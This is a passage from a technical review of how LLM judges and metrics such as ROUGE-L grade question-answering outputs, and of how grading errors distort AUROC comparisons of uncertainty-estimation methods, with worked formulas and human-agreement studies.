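Farquhar and colleagues prompt a language model to judge, yes or no, whether the proposed answer means the same as the expected one. For the fado question, the judge should output "yes" for "Fado is the national music of Portugal", which ROUGE-L rejected. A program then labels the answer correct if the output is "yes" and wrong if it is "no". Santilli and colleagues reused this prompt with a different judge, the open model Qwen2.5-72B.

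Judges sometimes don't follow the requested format, so the program needs a rule for replies it can't read. Valjakka and colleagues asked their judges for a short structured record with a label of 0 or 1 and a confidence. They repaired malformed replies automatically and excluded only those they couldn't repair. Counting every unreadable reply as "no" instead would increase the number of answers labelled wrong.

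*The Illusion of Progress* uses GPT-4o-mini as a judge to label each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse". The judge's prompt does not define a correct answer. It opens with an instruction to answer the question as briefly as possible, which looks like a leftover from the generators' prompt, and then gives four solved examples. In one of them, the reference is "Robert Downey Jr." and the answer is a full sentence that also names the character and the film series. This answer is labelled correct, which is the only indication in the prompt that extra detail is acceptable.

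Refusals need a separate rule. "I don't know" does not mean the same as the reference answer "Portugal", so a judge that follows the prompt of Farquhar and colleagues should label it wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* labels refusals separately but then counts them as wrong. Valjakka and colleagues label answers by whether they contain something false, so a refusal, which makes no false statement, counts with the correct answers.

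Whether refusals count as correct can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. In *The Illusion of Progress*, a Llama model with examples in its prompt refused 924 of 4,150 SQuAD questions, and the judge accepted 18.3% of its answers. If refusals counted as correct, the figure would be about 41%. The rule also affects the scores of uncertainty methods, since a method that gives high uncertainty to refused questions scores better when refusals count as incorrect.

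### "Means the same" and "is correct"

Asking whether an answer means the same as the reference is different from asking whether it is correct. Valjakka and colleagues make the difference precise by writing reference faithfulness and factual correctness as formulas. Let $a$ be the answer, $R$ the set of reference answers, and $\text{claims}(a)$ the separate statements that the answer makes. Write $R \models c$ if the reference gives enough evidence for a claim $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ if it contradicts $c$. In both formulas, 1 means that the answer is wrong:

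$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R)=\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, c\in\text{claims}(a):\ R\not\models c\right]$$

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R)=\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, c\in\text{claims}(a):\ R\models\neg c\ \lor\ \big(\text{verifiable}(c)\land\neg\,\text{true}(c)\big)\right]$$

The first formula measures reference faithfulness, and one unsupported claim is enough to make an answer unfaithful. The second measures factual correctness, and a claim is "verifiable" if it states a specific, checkable detail, such as a name, date or number.

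The two criteria agree on most simple cases but disagree when a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference doesn't mention, as chat models' answers often do.

Santilli and colleagues used a third criterion. Their annotators had to decide whether the answer was equivalent to the reference in the context of the question, ignoring anything they knew about the subject. They accepted extra detail unless it introduced a contradiction. The table shows how all three criteria apply to the fado question, where the reference is "Portugal".

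| Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness | Same meaning, extra detail allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | correct | correct | correct |
| Portugal, whose capital is Lisbon | **wrong** | correct | correct |
| Portugal, whose capital is Madrid | wrong | wrong | **correct** |
| Spain | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| I'm not sure | correct | correct | **wrong** |

The answer with Madrid passes in the last column because the reference doesn't mention a capital, so an annotator who ignores outside knowledge has no grounds to reject it.

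It isn't obvious which column describes a judge that uses the prompt from Farquhar and colleagues. The judge must decide whether the answers mean the same, but the prompt doesn't specify whether an added detail changes the meaning. Valjakka and colleagues classify it as a faithfulness prompt because the judge's task is to compare the answer with the reference, not to verify facts, but they did not test it. Among the human comparisons here, only the one by Santilli and colleagues tested this prompt, and the judge agreed well with people who accepted extra detail. That suggests the last column applies, at least for answers of one brief sentence, which leave little room for elaboration.

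### Seven judges and 900 labelled answers

Valjakka and colleagues used their 900 answers to measure how much the grading criterion matters. They had drawn the 300 questions about equally from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and TruthfulQA questions invite common misconceptions. The models that generated the answers, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, were not told to be brief, and 258 answers were cut off at the length limit.

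One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, first comparing each answer with the reference. If that did not settle a claim, the annotator could consult Wikipedia or search the web. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271 (90.3%).

Two people who labelled at random would also agree on many answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

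$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The two annotators had a raw agreement of 0.903 and a chance agreement of about 0.50, which gives a κ of 0.808 (95% interval 0.729 to 0.879). They agreed least on TruthfulQA (0.690). We can't expect a judge to match the first annotator's labels much better than a second person does.

Seven judges then graded the same answers. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ran through commercial interfaces. The other three were small open models, two of which had generated some of the answers they graded. Each judge used several prompts. Under the faithfulness prompt, an answer is wrong if it contains any claim that the reference doesn't support, and the judge may not use outside knowledge. Under the factual prompt, a claim doesn't contradict the reference just because the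 reference omits it, and the judge works through five yes-or-no questions.

The table adds up the errors over the three generators. The annotator had labelled 499 of the answers correct and 401 wrong.

| Judge | Correct answers rejected, faithfulness prompt | Correct answers rejected, factual prompt | Wrong answers accepted, faithfulness prompt | Wrong answers accepted, factual prompt | κ on Mistral answers, faithfulness prompt | κ on Mistral answers, factual prompt |
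|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 76 | 4 | 47 | 0.021 | 0.619 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 54 | 43 | 58 | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 58 | 15 | 66 | 0.194 | 0.626 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 | 65 | 50 | 90 | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 | 51 | 61 | 136 | 0.378 | 0.496 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 | 95 | 48 | 122 | 0.213 | 0.428 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 26 | 108 | 260 | 0.278 | 0.218 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers and all 153 wrong ones. Its raw agreement with the annotator was still 52%, because about half of the answers were wrong, but κ was 0.021. An AUROC computed from these labels would compare three "correct" answers with 297 "wrong" ones. With the factual prompt, the same judge rejected 40 correct answers and accepted 17 wrong ones.

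Claude Opus 4.7's κ on the Mistral answers barely changed, at 0.693 with the faithfulness prompt and 0.706 with the factual one. The faithfulness prompt tells the judge to reject unsupported claims, so GPT-5.4 seems to have followed it literally, while Claude Opus 4.7 accepted many answers that the stated definition excludes. Valjakka and colleagues do not know why the two models applied the same prompt so differently. They had no human labels for reference faithfulness, so their figures can't show which judge applied that criterion more accurately. Replacing one strong judge with another can change most of the labels if the prompt specifies the wrong criterion.

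With the factual prompt, every judge rejected fewer correct answers but accepted more wrong ones. Part of that increase is inevitable, since a judge that rejects nearly everything accepts few wrong answers. But the factual criterion is also harder to apply. A judge can reject "Portugal, whose capital is Madrid" only if it has learned the capital of Portugal. The labels therefore depend on what the judge has learned, and it will accept false details that it doesn't recognise.

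Llama-3-8B performed worst, accepting 117 of the 153 wrong Mistral answers with the factual prompt. Before the experiment, all seven judges had passed a test of six simple cases, including a right answer with a true addition and another with a false addition. A judge that passes such a test can follow the rule on clean examples but may still be inaccurate on real answers.

Claude Opus 4.7 with the factual prompt did best, disagreeing with the annotator on 112 of the 900 answers (12.4%). The second annotator disagreed with the first on 9.7% of a smaller set. GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 reached κ values between 0.756 and 0.779 on answers from Llama and Gemma, not far below the 0.808 between human annotators. With the factual prompt, all judges did worse on Mistral's answers than on those from the other generators.

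Answer length may explain some of this. With the factual prompt, the same three judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of at most 32 tokens, 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more, and 20% to 23% of answers that broke off. Long answers contain more claims to disagree about. However, most of the broken-off answers came from TruthfulQA, on which the two people also agreed less, so these figures cannot separate the effect of length from that of the questions.

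The commercial judges also agreed with each other somewhat more than with the annotator. With factual prompts, the average κ was 0.78 between judges and about 0.71 between judge and annotator. Some of the gap may reflect the annotator's mistakes, but the judges may also share some errors, which averaging their grades would not remove.

### The criterion matters more than the layout of the prompt

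The factual and faithfulness prompts use different criteria, but the factual prompt is also longer, with numbered rules and a decision tree, and this alone might have improved the labels. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a faithfulness prompt with a decision tree and a short factual prompt without one, then ran all four prompts with GPT-5-mini on the same 900 answers.

| Prompt | κ | Correct answers rejected (of 499) | Wrong answers accepted (of 401) |
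|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, short | 0.409 | 266 | 13 |
| Faithfulness, with decision tree | 0.305 | 317 | 15 |
| Factual, short | 0.714 | 60 | 67 |
| Factual, with decision tree | 0.739 | 56 | 60 |

Changing the criterion from faithfulness to factuality raised κ by 0.305 with the short prompts and by 0.434 with the long ones. Adding a decision tree to the factual prompt raised κ by only 0.025, and adding one to the faithfulness prompt lowered it. A third factual prompt, with further rules for unusual references, did no better than the second for GPT-5-mini. Most of the improvement seems to come from a one-sentence rule in the short factual prompt that information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true.

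Even with the control, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the definition as cleanly as the table suggests. Both faithfulness prompts forbid the judge to use outside knowledge, and both factual prompts drop this ban, so some of the gain may come from lifting the ban rather than from changing the definition. This matters little in practice, because nobody can apply the factual criterion without outside knowledge.

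A second experiment tested whether added detail causes the rejections. Valjakka and colleagues took the 140 answers that both annotators had labelled correct and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reduce each to its core answer by only deleting words. People then checked the shortened versions and discarded two, which left 138 pairs. The average length fell from 48.4 words to 15.6.

GPT-5-mini graded both versions with the faithfulness prompt. It rejected 73 of the original answers (52.9%) but only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%), a drop of 29.7 percentage points (95% interval 21.0 to 38.4). Forty-five answers changed from rejected to accepted, and four changed the other way. For example, when asked which city the River Yarra flows through, the generator answered Melbourne and added that it is the capital of the state of Victoria. The judge rejected this answer but accepted it without the addition.

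Each answer was graded with and without its elaboration, so the comparison is strong evidence that elaboration causes many of the rejections. Elaboration doesn't explain all of them, since 28 answers failed in both versions. The experiment also covered only correct answers. Trimming all answers before grading would be risky, because the deleted part of a wrong answer may be the false part.

### Overlap, similarity and entailment against the same labels

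The older graders can also be compared with the judges on the 900 labels. BERTScore, with its best cut-off for each generator, rejected 128 correct answers and accepted 127 wrong ones. Its κ ranged from 0.387 to 0.486, and that of ROUGE-L from 0.403 to 0.483. The entailment model with a cut-off of 0.5 rejected nearly every answer, and its κ ranged from 0.025 to 0.053.

Valjakka and colleagues also tested METEOR and BARTScore to check that the result wasn't specific to these graders. METEOR measures word overlap and also matches synonyms, while BARTScore measures the probability a language model assigns to one text given the other. Their average κ values, again with the best cut-offs, were between 0.335 and 0.411. None of the reference-based measures came close to the κ values of the commercial judges with the factual prompt.

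With the faithfulness prompt, however, GPT-5.4 made 385 errors, compared with 245 for ROUGE-L. The ROUGE-L count is optimistic because the researchers chose its cut-offs using the same labels they scored it on, but it rose only to 258 when they tested the cut-offs on answers not used to choose them. Counting shared words therefore matched the factual labels more accurately than a much more capable model that was asked about faithfulness instead of factual correctness.

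Whether ROUGE-L mostly accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones depends on the cut-off. Valjakka and colleagues describe it as prone to accepting wrong answers, which is true at the tuned cut-offs of 0.03 to 0.07. At the customary 0.3, its typical error is to reject a correct answer, so the study's label "lenient" does not apply to papers that use that cut-off.

### What the other human comparisons measured

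Santilli and colleagues collected the most labels per answer. They sampled 150 questions each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and had Qwen2.5-7B answer each in a single sentence. Crowdworkers gave each of the 450 answers four labels. As described above, AlignScore and the prompted judge agreed with people best, followed by ROUGE-L recall. Some overlap and embedding graders showed no agreement because their cut-offs were badly placed.

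This supports the use of a judge, but the judge and the annotators had nearly the same task. Both received the question, the reference and the answer, and decided whether the answer meant the same as the reference. The instructions barred annotators from checking anything. If the reference was out of date, or the answer contained a false detail missing from the reference, the annotators and the judge could agree on a label that was factually wrong. The study therefore shows that the judge can replace people at comparing answers with references, but not that the labels separate true answers from false ones.

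The human comparison in *The Illusion of Progress* is smaller and harder to interpret. Three annotators labelled 200 Mistral answers to NQ-Open questions as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and agreed with each other well (κ = 0.799). The comparison with their labels gave these figures, in which a "positive" is an answer labelled wrong:

| Grader | Precision | Recall | F1 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
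| GPT-4o-mini judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.832 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE-L, cut-off 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.565 | 0.142 |

The paper describes ROUGE inconsistently. Its abstract reports high recall and extremely low precision, but the section on the human study reports high precision and many missed errors. The numbers in the table support the abstract.

The reported numbers match a sample of 70 wrong and 130 correct answers, in which each grader caught 67 of the wrong answers and missed three. The judge also rejected 24 correct answers, and ROUGE-L rejected 100. These counts give a Cohen's κ of 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE-L, so the column headed "Agreement" must contain κ rather than the share of matching labels, which would be 86.5% for the judge and 48.5% for ROUGE-L.

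The contrast is large, but the way the answers were chosen makes it larger than it would be in ordinary use. *The Illusion of Progress* describes the sample in one passage as a random selection with a balanced share of cases in which ROUGE and the judge disagree, and in the appendix as built from such disagreements. The sample can't consist only of disagreements, because exactly one grader would then be right on each answer, and the recovered counts rule that out. Those counts imply that the graders disagreed on between 76 and 130 of the 200 answers.

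The sample also has an unusually high share of correct answers. The judge accepted 54.5% of them, compared with 39.0% of all Mistral answers to NQ-Open without examples in the prompt and 35.8% with examples. Because the figures of 0.723 and 0.142 come from a set chosen to expose differences, they are good evidence that people usually side with the judge when it disagrees with ROUGE-L, but not of how often either grader errs on a whole dataset.

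The three studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| | Valjakka and colleagues | Santilli and colleagues | *The Illusion of Progress* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 900 | 450 | 200 |
| Generators | three | one | one |
| Human labels per answer | one, and two for 300 answers | four | three |
| Task for the annotators | find a contradicted or false claim | compare meaning with the reference | choose correct, incorrect or refusal |
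| Outside knowledge | allowed | forbidden | not specified |
| Refusals count as | correct | wrong | wrong |
| Choice of answers | random questions | random | includes many disagreements between graders |

"Agreement with people" has at least two meanings. For Santilli and colleagues it means that a grader compares texts as people do, while for Valjakka and colleagues it means that a grader finds the same factual errors as a person who can look things up. A grader with high agreement in the first sense may not have it in the second, and the gap should be widest for long answers, which contain more details that the reference leaves out.

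How to define a correct answer depends on what the uncertainty method is for. If a system is meant to warn users about any false statement in an answer, the labels should reflect whether everything in the answer is true. If it only has to flag wrong answers to the question asked, comparing the core answer with the reference may be enough. The choice hardly matters when answers are one or two words long, because they have no added detail to grade.

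The human labels have weaknesses too. One person produced most of the labels collected by Valjakka and colleagues, who did not record how often that person looked something up. Annotators could also use AI tools to help check facts, though not as the only basis for a label. Frequent use of these tools might have moved their labels slightly towards the judges' labels.

### The same judge, asked again

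Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how often a language-model judge changes its verdict when given the same prompt repeatedly. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two answers to each of 29 tasks 50 times, at a temperature of 1, to decide which was better. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict for the same task. The disagreement was concentrated in a minority of tasks. The median rate per task was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but one task reached 56%. A rate above 50% is possible because the judges could also declare a tie.

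Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some variation remained even though the models should always choose the most probable word at that setting. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the way providers run the models, for instance to rounding differences when they process several requests together. Wording mattered in this study as well, since a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases.

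These rates probably overstate how often correctness labels would change between runs. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that were hard to tell apart, whereas short factual answers are usually clearly right or wrong. On the knowledge tasks, which are the closest to question answering, fewer than 5% of verdicts differed from the majority, though there were only three such tasks. The order of the two answers also varied between runs, and at least one judge favoured whichever came first. Some of the reversals may therefore be due to answer order, which doesn't matter when a judge labels a single answer.

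Valjakka and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini twice on the same 900 answers with the same two prompts, once for the main comparison and once to test prompt layout, which provides a small repeat test with actual correctness labels. The error counts from the two runs imply that at least 10 labels changed with the factual prompt and at least 15 with the faithfulness prompt. The real numbers may be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the counts. They are still probably small compared with the effect of the criterion, since switching between the two short prompts changed 29.6% of all labels.

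Even a few changed labels can affect comparisons between judges. On the answers from Llama-3-8B, GPT-5-mini with the factual prompt had a κ of 0.756 in the first run and 0.811 in the second. In the main comparison, GPT-5.4 (0.779) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.764) both fell between those two values on the same answers. A difference of a few hundredths on 300 answers is therefore too small to show which of two judges is better.

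## What wrong labels do to AUROC

Even the most accurate judge in the comparison by Valjakka and colleagues disagreed with the annotator on 12.4% of the answers. The effect of grading errors on an AUROC depends on which answers are mislabeled as well as how many. In the example with six answers, one wrong label lowered the AUROC, and a different one raised it. If a grader's errors are unrelated to the uncertainty scores, a simple formula gives their average effect, and the methods usually keep their order. If the errors are related to the scores, they can raise one method's AUROC and lower another's.

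### Errors unrelated to the uncertainty score

Santilli and colleagues derive the effect of unrelated errors on AUROC in an appendix. Errors are unrelated if, among answers with the same true label, the uncertainty score doesn't help predict which ones the grader gets wrong. The derivation uses the false-correct share α, which is the share of answers the grader labels correct that are really wrong, and the false-wrong share β, which is the share of answers it labels wrong that are really correct.

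$$\alpha = P(h=0 \mid \hat h=1), \qquad \beta = P(h=1 \mid \hat h=0)$$

The appendix calls α the false-positive rate and β the false-negative rate, which is misleading. A false-positive rate is normally the share of wrong answers that the grader labelled correct, whereas α is the share of answers labelled correct that are actually wrong. The two can differ a lot. With its best cut-offs, ROUGE-L labelled as correct 197 of the 401 wrong answers collected by Valjakka and colleagues, a false-positive rate of 49% in the usual sense. It labelled 648 answers correct in total, so α was 30%.

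The measured AUROC is computed over pairs of answers, one labelled correct and one labelled wrong. Each label can be right or mistaken, so there are four kinds of pair. $A$ denotes the true AUROC.

| Answer labelled correct | Answer labelled wrong | Share of pairs | Probability that the answer labelled correct has the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| really correct | really wrong | (1 − α)(1 − β) | A |
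| really wrong | really correct | αβ | 1 − A |
| really correct | really correct | (1 − α)β | 1/2 |
| really wrong | really wrong | α(1 − β) | 1/2 |

When both labels are right, the probability is the true AUROC, $A$. When both are wrong, the two answers are swapped, so the probability is $1-A$, provided no two scores are equal. In the other two rows, both answers have the same true label. Because the labelling errors are unrelated to the score, either answer is equally likely to have the lower score.

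Multiplying the last two columns and adding the rows gives the measured AUROC:

$$\hat A = (1-\alpha)(1-\beta)A + \alpha\beta(1-A) + \tfrac12(1-\alpha)\beta + \tfrac12\alpha(1-\beta)$$

The terms containing $A$ have the combined coefficient $(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)-\alpha\beta$, which equals $1-\alpha-\beta$. The remaining terms add up to $(\alpha+\beta)/2$. Therefore

$$\hat A = \tfrac12 + (1-\alpha-\beta)\left(A-\tfrac12\right)$$

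The appendix stops at the four-term version, but the short form is older. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved it for any scoring method in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, while studying how to train classifiers on unreliable labels. They started from the balanced error, the average of the error rates on the two true classes at a given cut-off. Wrong labels shrink the balanced error towards one half by the same factor, and AUROC can be written as an average of balanced errors over many cut-offs. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a shorter proof using the same four kinds of pair.

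In the six-answer example, mislabelling one of the three correct answers makes α zero and β one quarter, so the formula gives an AUROC of 0.79. The measured AUROC is 0.63, 0.75 or 1.00, depending on which answer is mislabelled, and these three values average 0.79. The formula therefore gives the average over all possible errors, and the AUROC measured on a small test set can be far from that average.

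### Lower scores and smaller gaps

According to the formula, independent errors multiply the distance of every method's AUROC from 0.5 by the same factor. Santilli and colleagues call the measured AUROC "unbiased" under such errors in their main text, but their appendix shows that it is biased towards 0.5. On average, the methods keep their order as long as α + β is below 1. If the sum is 1, every method gets 0.5, and if it is larger, the order reverses.

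This condition is easy to meet, because the grader only has to accept a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. Even the strict entailment model that Valjakka and colleagues tested met it, accepting 6% of correct answers and 1.5% of wrong ones.

Wrong labels lower a method's true AUROC, $A$, by $(\alpha+\beta)(A-\tfrac12)$, so the best method loses the most. If α + β is 0.2, a true AUROC of 1.00 becomes 0.90, 0.80 becomes 0.74 and 0.60 becomes 0.58. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) calls label noise a "quality-dependent compressor" for this reason, and confirms the pattern in simulations with 5%, 10% and 20% wrong labels.

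The next table applies the formula to the error counts of five graders from the comparison by Valjakka and colleagues, treating the graders' errors as unrelated to the uncertainty scores. The last column gives the estimated number of questions needed to detect a given gap between two methods, as a multiple of the number needed with perfect labels. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of questions, so if wrong labels halve a gap, an evaluator needs about four times as many questions to detect it.

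| Grader | α | β | 1 − α − β | A true 0.80 becomes | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual prompt | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 1.8 times |
| GPT-5.4, factual prompt | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.9 times |
| ROUGE-L, best cut-offs | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 3.9 times |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 4.4 times |
| Entailment model, cut-off 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 11 times |

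An AUROC lead of 0.04 shrinks to 0.03 with the best judges and to 0.02 with ROUGE-L. Many published comparisons rank one method above another based on differences of this size.

The number of labelling errors is a poor predictor of how much AUROC shrinks. GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness prompt made far more errors than ROUGE-L, but both shrink AUROC by nearly the same factor. GPT-5.4 labelled only 122 answers as correct, and 118 of them were, so its α is very low, which partly offsets its high β.

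### The effect of generator accuracy

Ielanskyi and colleagues give a different formula for random errors. If the grader flips each label with probability $p$, whatever the answer, they get

$$\hat A = A(1-2p) + p$$

This is the earlier formula with both α and β equal to $p$. But flipping labels at a fixed rate makes α and β equal to $p$ only if half of the answers are really correct. Ielanskyi and colleagues state this assumption in their appendix. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* makes the same assumption, and its estimate of the average shift, $p\,|2A-1|$, agrees with theirs.

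To drop the assumption, let $\pi$ be the share of answers that are really correct, which is the generator's accuracy. Let $\rho_+$ be the probability that the grader rejects a correct answer and $\rho_-$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Menon and colleagues convert these rates into α and β:

$$\alpha = \frac{(1-\pi)\rho_-}{\hat\pi}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\pi\rho_+}{1-\hat\pi}, \qquad \hat\pi = \pi(1-\rho_+) + (1-\pi)\rho_-$$

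Here $\hat\pi$ is the share of answers that the grader labels correct.

Suppose a grader flips 10% of labels at random and a method has a true AUROC of 0.80. If 500 of 1,000 answers are correct, the grader mislabels 50 correct answers and 50 wrong ones. The answers labelled correct and the answers labelled wrong then each contain 10% errors, and the measured AUROC is 0.74. If 800 of the answers are correct, the grader wrongly rejects 80 and wrongly accepts 20. It labels 740 answers correct, of which 20 are actually wrong, so α is 0.03. It labels the other 260 wrong, of which 80 are actually correct, so β is 0.31. The measured AUROC falls to 0.70, although the method and the grader's error rate are the same as before.

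| Generator accuracy | α | β | A true 0.80 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 80% | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 96% | 0.005 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

An accuracy of 20% lowers the score as much as one of 80%. Accuracies near the bottom of the table are common. In the question-answering experiments of Ielanskyi and colleagues, the generators' accuracy ranged from 54% for a Llama-3 model on CoQA to 96% for a Qwen2.5 model on SQuAD. With 10% random errors, a method that was equally good in both cases would score 0.74 on CoQA and 0.58 on SQuAD, whereas their formula gives 0.74 for both.

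Even random errors therefore distort comparisons between generators or datasets. If a method's true AUROC is 0.80 on a generator that is right half the time and 0.84 on one that is right 80% of the time, its measured AUROC would be 0.74 and 0.73. The method would seem to work slightly worse on the stronger generator, although it works better there.

Averages over several datasets have the same problem, because errors shrink the gaps more on some datasets than on others. Suppose method A leads method B by 0.04 on a dataset with 50% accuracy, and B leads A by 0.06 on a dataset with 96% accuracy. B is better on average, but label errors shrink the leads to 0.032 and 0.016, so A appears better on average. The guarantee about order therefore applies to methods that score the same answers with the same labels, but not necessarily to averages over datasets.

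### Errors related to the uncertainty score

The independent case requires that grading errors be unrelated to the uncertainty score. Santilli and colleagues explain that this often fails because the uncertainty method and the grader both depend on the question and the answer, even though the method usually doesn't use the grader's labels and the grader doesn't use the uncertainty scores. If a property of the answer, such as its length, raises the uncertainty score and also makes the grader more likely to reject a correct answer, the errors are related to the score.

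A constructed example shows how this can reverse a ranking. A generator gives 600 correct and 400 wrong answers. The grader rejects all the wrong answers but also 100 of the correct ones, so α is 0 and β is 0.2. Method X scores these 100 answers like any other correct answers. Method Y gives them the same range of high uncertainty scores as wrong answers, perhaps because they are long. Each number is the probability that the answer named first has the lower uncertainty score.

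| Comparison | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct answer and wrong answer | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rejected correct answer and wrong answer | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| **True AUROC** | **0.80** | **0.75** |
| Accepted correct answer and rejected correct answer | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| **Measured AUROC** | **0.74** | **0.80** |

The true AUROC is the average of the first two rows, weighted by the 500 accepted and 100 rejected correct answers. The measured AUROC takes 80% of its pairs from the first row and 20% from the fourth. Method Y scores the 100 rejected correct answers as if they were wrong, which matches the grader's error and raises Y's measured AUROC above its true value. Method X's measured AUROC is 0.06 below its true value because X scores those answers properly.

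*Reducing decision errors in the paired comparison of the diagnostic accuracy* describes a similar problem in medical statistics. Misclassified cases in a trial of two screening tests can bias the tests' AUROCs by different amounts, so the observed difference can be larger or smaller than the true one.

Santilli and colleagues also try to prove the direction of the bias. They consider a grader that is more likely to wrongly accept an answer when the method is more confident in it. They argue that the method then does better in each of the four kinds of pair than it would with independent errors, and conclude that the measured AUROC is higher than the true one.

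This conclusion doesn't follow. If the method does better in all four kinds of pair, its measured AUROC is higher than the formula for independent errors predicts. But that prediction is below the true AUROC, so the measured AUROC can still be higher or lower than the true one. A correlation alone also doesn't guarantee that the method does better in all four kinds of pair. One sufficient condition is that, among answers with the same true label, the grader becomes steadily less likely to accept an answer as its uncertainty score rises.

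Unfavourable errors always deflate the score of a method that is better than chance, while favourable ones may or may not inflate it, provided that the unfavourable errors make the method do worse in all four kinds of pair than independent errors would. Its measured AUROC is then below the prediction for independent errors, which is already below the true value.

In the CoQA results of Kuhn and colleagues, exact match makes errors that favour semantic entropy but still lower its AUROC. This calculation treats the labels from ROUGE-L above 0.3 as the truth, which is only an approximation. Exact match never accepts an answer that ROUGE-L rejects, so α is 0. It cuts the share of answers labelled correct from 82.4% to 64.6%, so about half of the answers it labels wrong are correct (β ≈ 0.50). With independent errors, the AUROC of semantic entropy should fall from 0.767 to 0.633. It fell only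 to 0.675, so the correct answers that exact match rejected must have had higher uncertainty scores than those it accepted. This left the AUROC about 0.04 higher than independent errors would have, but still below its original value.

Ielanskyi and colleagues approach dependent errors differently, by splitting the answers into those with the right label and those with a wrong one. Let $A_U$ be the method's AUROC among the properly labelled ("undistorted") answers and $A_D$ its AUROC among the mislabelled ("distorted") ones, both computed with true labels. In the notation used here, their result is

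$$\hat A = (1-\alpha)(1-\beta)A_U - \alpha\beta A_D + \tfrac12(\alpha+\beta)$$

They conclude that the distortion depends on the share of mislabelled answers and on how differently the method performs in the two groups. This helps explain why one grader can affect two methods differently, but the equation isn't exact, because it assigns a probability of one half, "by symmetry", to every pair of one properly labelled and one mislabelled answer. That value is justified only if the errors are unrelated to the score.

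For methods X and Y, $A_U$ is 0.80 and α is 0, so the equation gives 0.74 for both. It misses the whole advantage of Y, which comes from the pairs that the equation sets to one half. With the α and β of GPT-5.4 and the factual prompt, these pairs make up 24% of all pairs, while pairs with two mislabelled answers make up less than 2%. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested the equation on synthetic data and found practically no bias. If their simulation placed its errors at random, as seems likely, it could not have exposed this problem.

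None of these results predicts the size of the distortion, which depends on how strongly the errors are related to each method's scores. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* does give an upper limit. If half of the answers are correct, $e$ wrong labels among $N$ answers can move an AUROC by at most $2e/N$, whichever labels are wrong. For the best judge in the comparison by Valjakka and colleagues, the limit is about 0.25. That is more than twice the lead of semantic entropy over P(True) in the results of Farquhar and colleagues, so the limit alone can't show that wrong labels leave a ranking of methods unchanged.

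### Conditions that preserve a ranking

When two methods score the same answers, the measured gap between their AUROCs is the true gap multiplied by 1 − α − β, plus the difference between the advantages the two methods get from dependent errors. The better method stays ahead only if its reduced lead is larger than any net advantage the errors give its rival. In the example, X's lead shrinks to 0.04, but the errors give Y a net advantage of 0.10, so Y comes out ahead by 0.06.

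A ranking therefore stays correct despite dependent errors if they help or harm all methods about equally, or if the true gaps are large. Two methods whose scores depend on length in the same way are fairly safe to compare, even with a grader that is biased by length. The ranking is most likely to be wrong when the methods work differently and their scores are close. Checking whether a particular grader distorts the ranking requires true labels for at least some of the answers.

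Research on training with unreliable labels offers another condition. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, study errors whose probability varies from one example to the next. In general, the scoring method with the highest AUROC on the wrong labels need not be the best one on the true labels. They prove that it is when the errors have a particular structure:

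- The probability of an error depends on the example only through a quantity that ranks the examples by their true probability of being correct.
- Errors are most frequent for borderline examples and become rarer towards the clear cases on either side.
- As the true probability of being correct rises, the probability of rejecting a correct example minus that of accepting a wrong one never increases.
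- For every example, the probability of rejecting it if it is correct and the probability of accepting it if it is wrong add up to less than 1.

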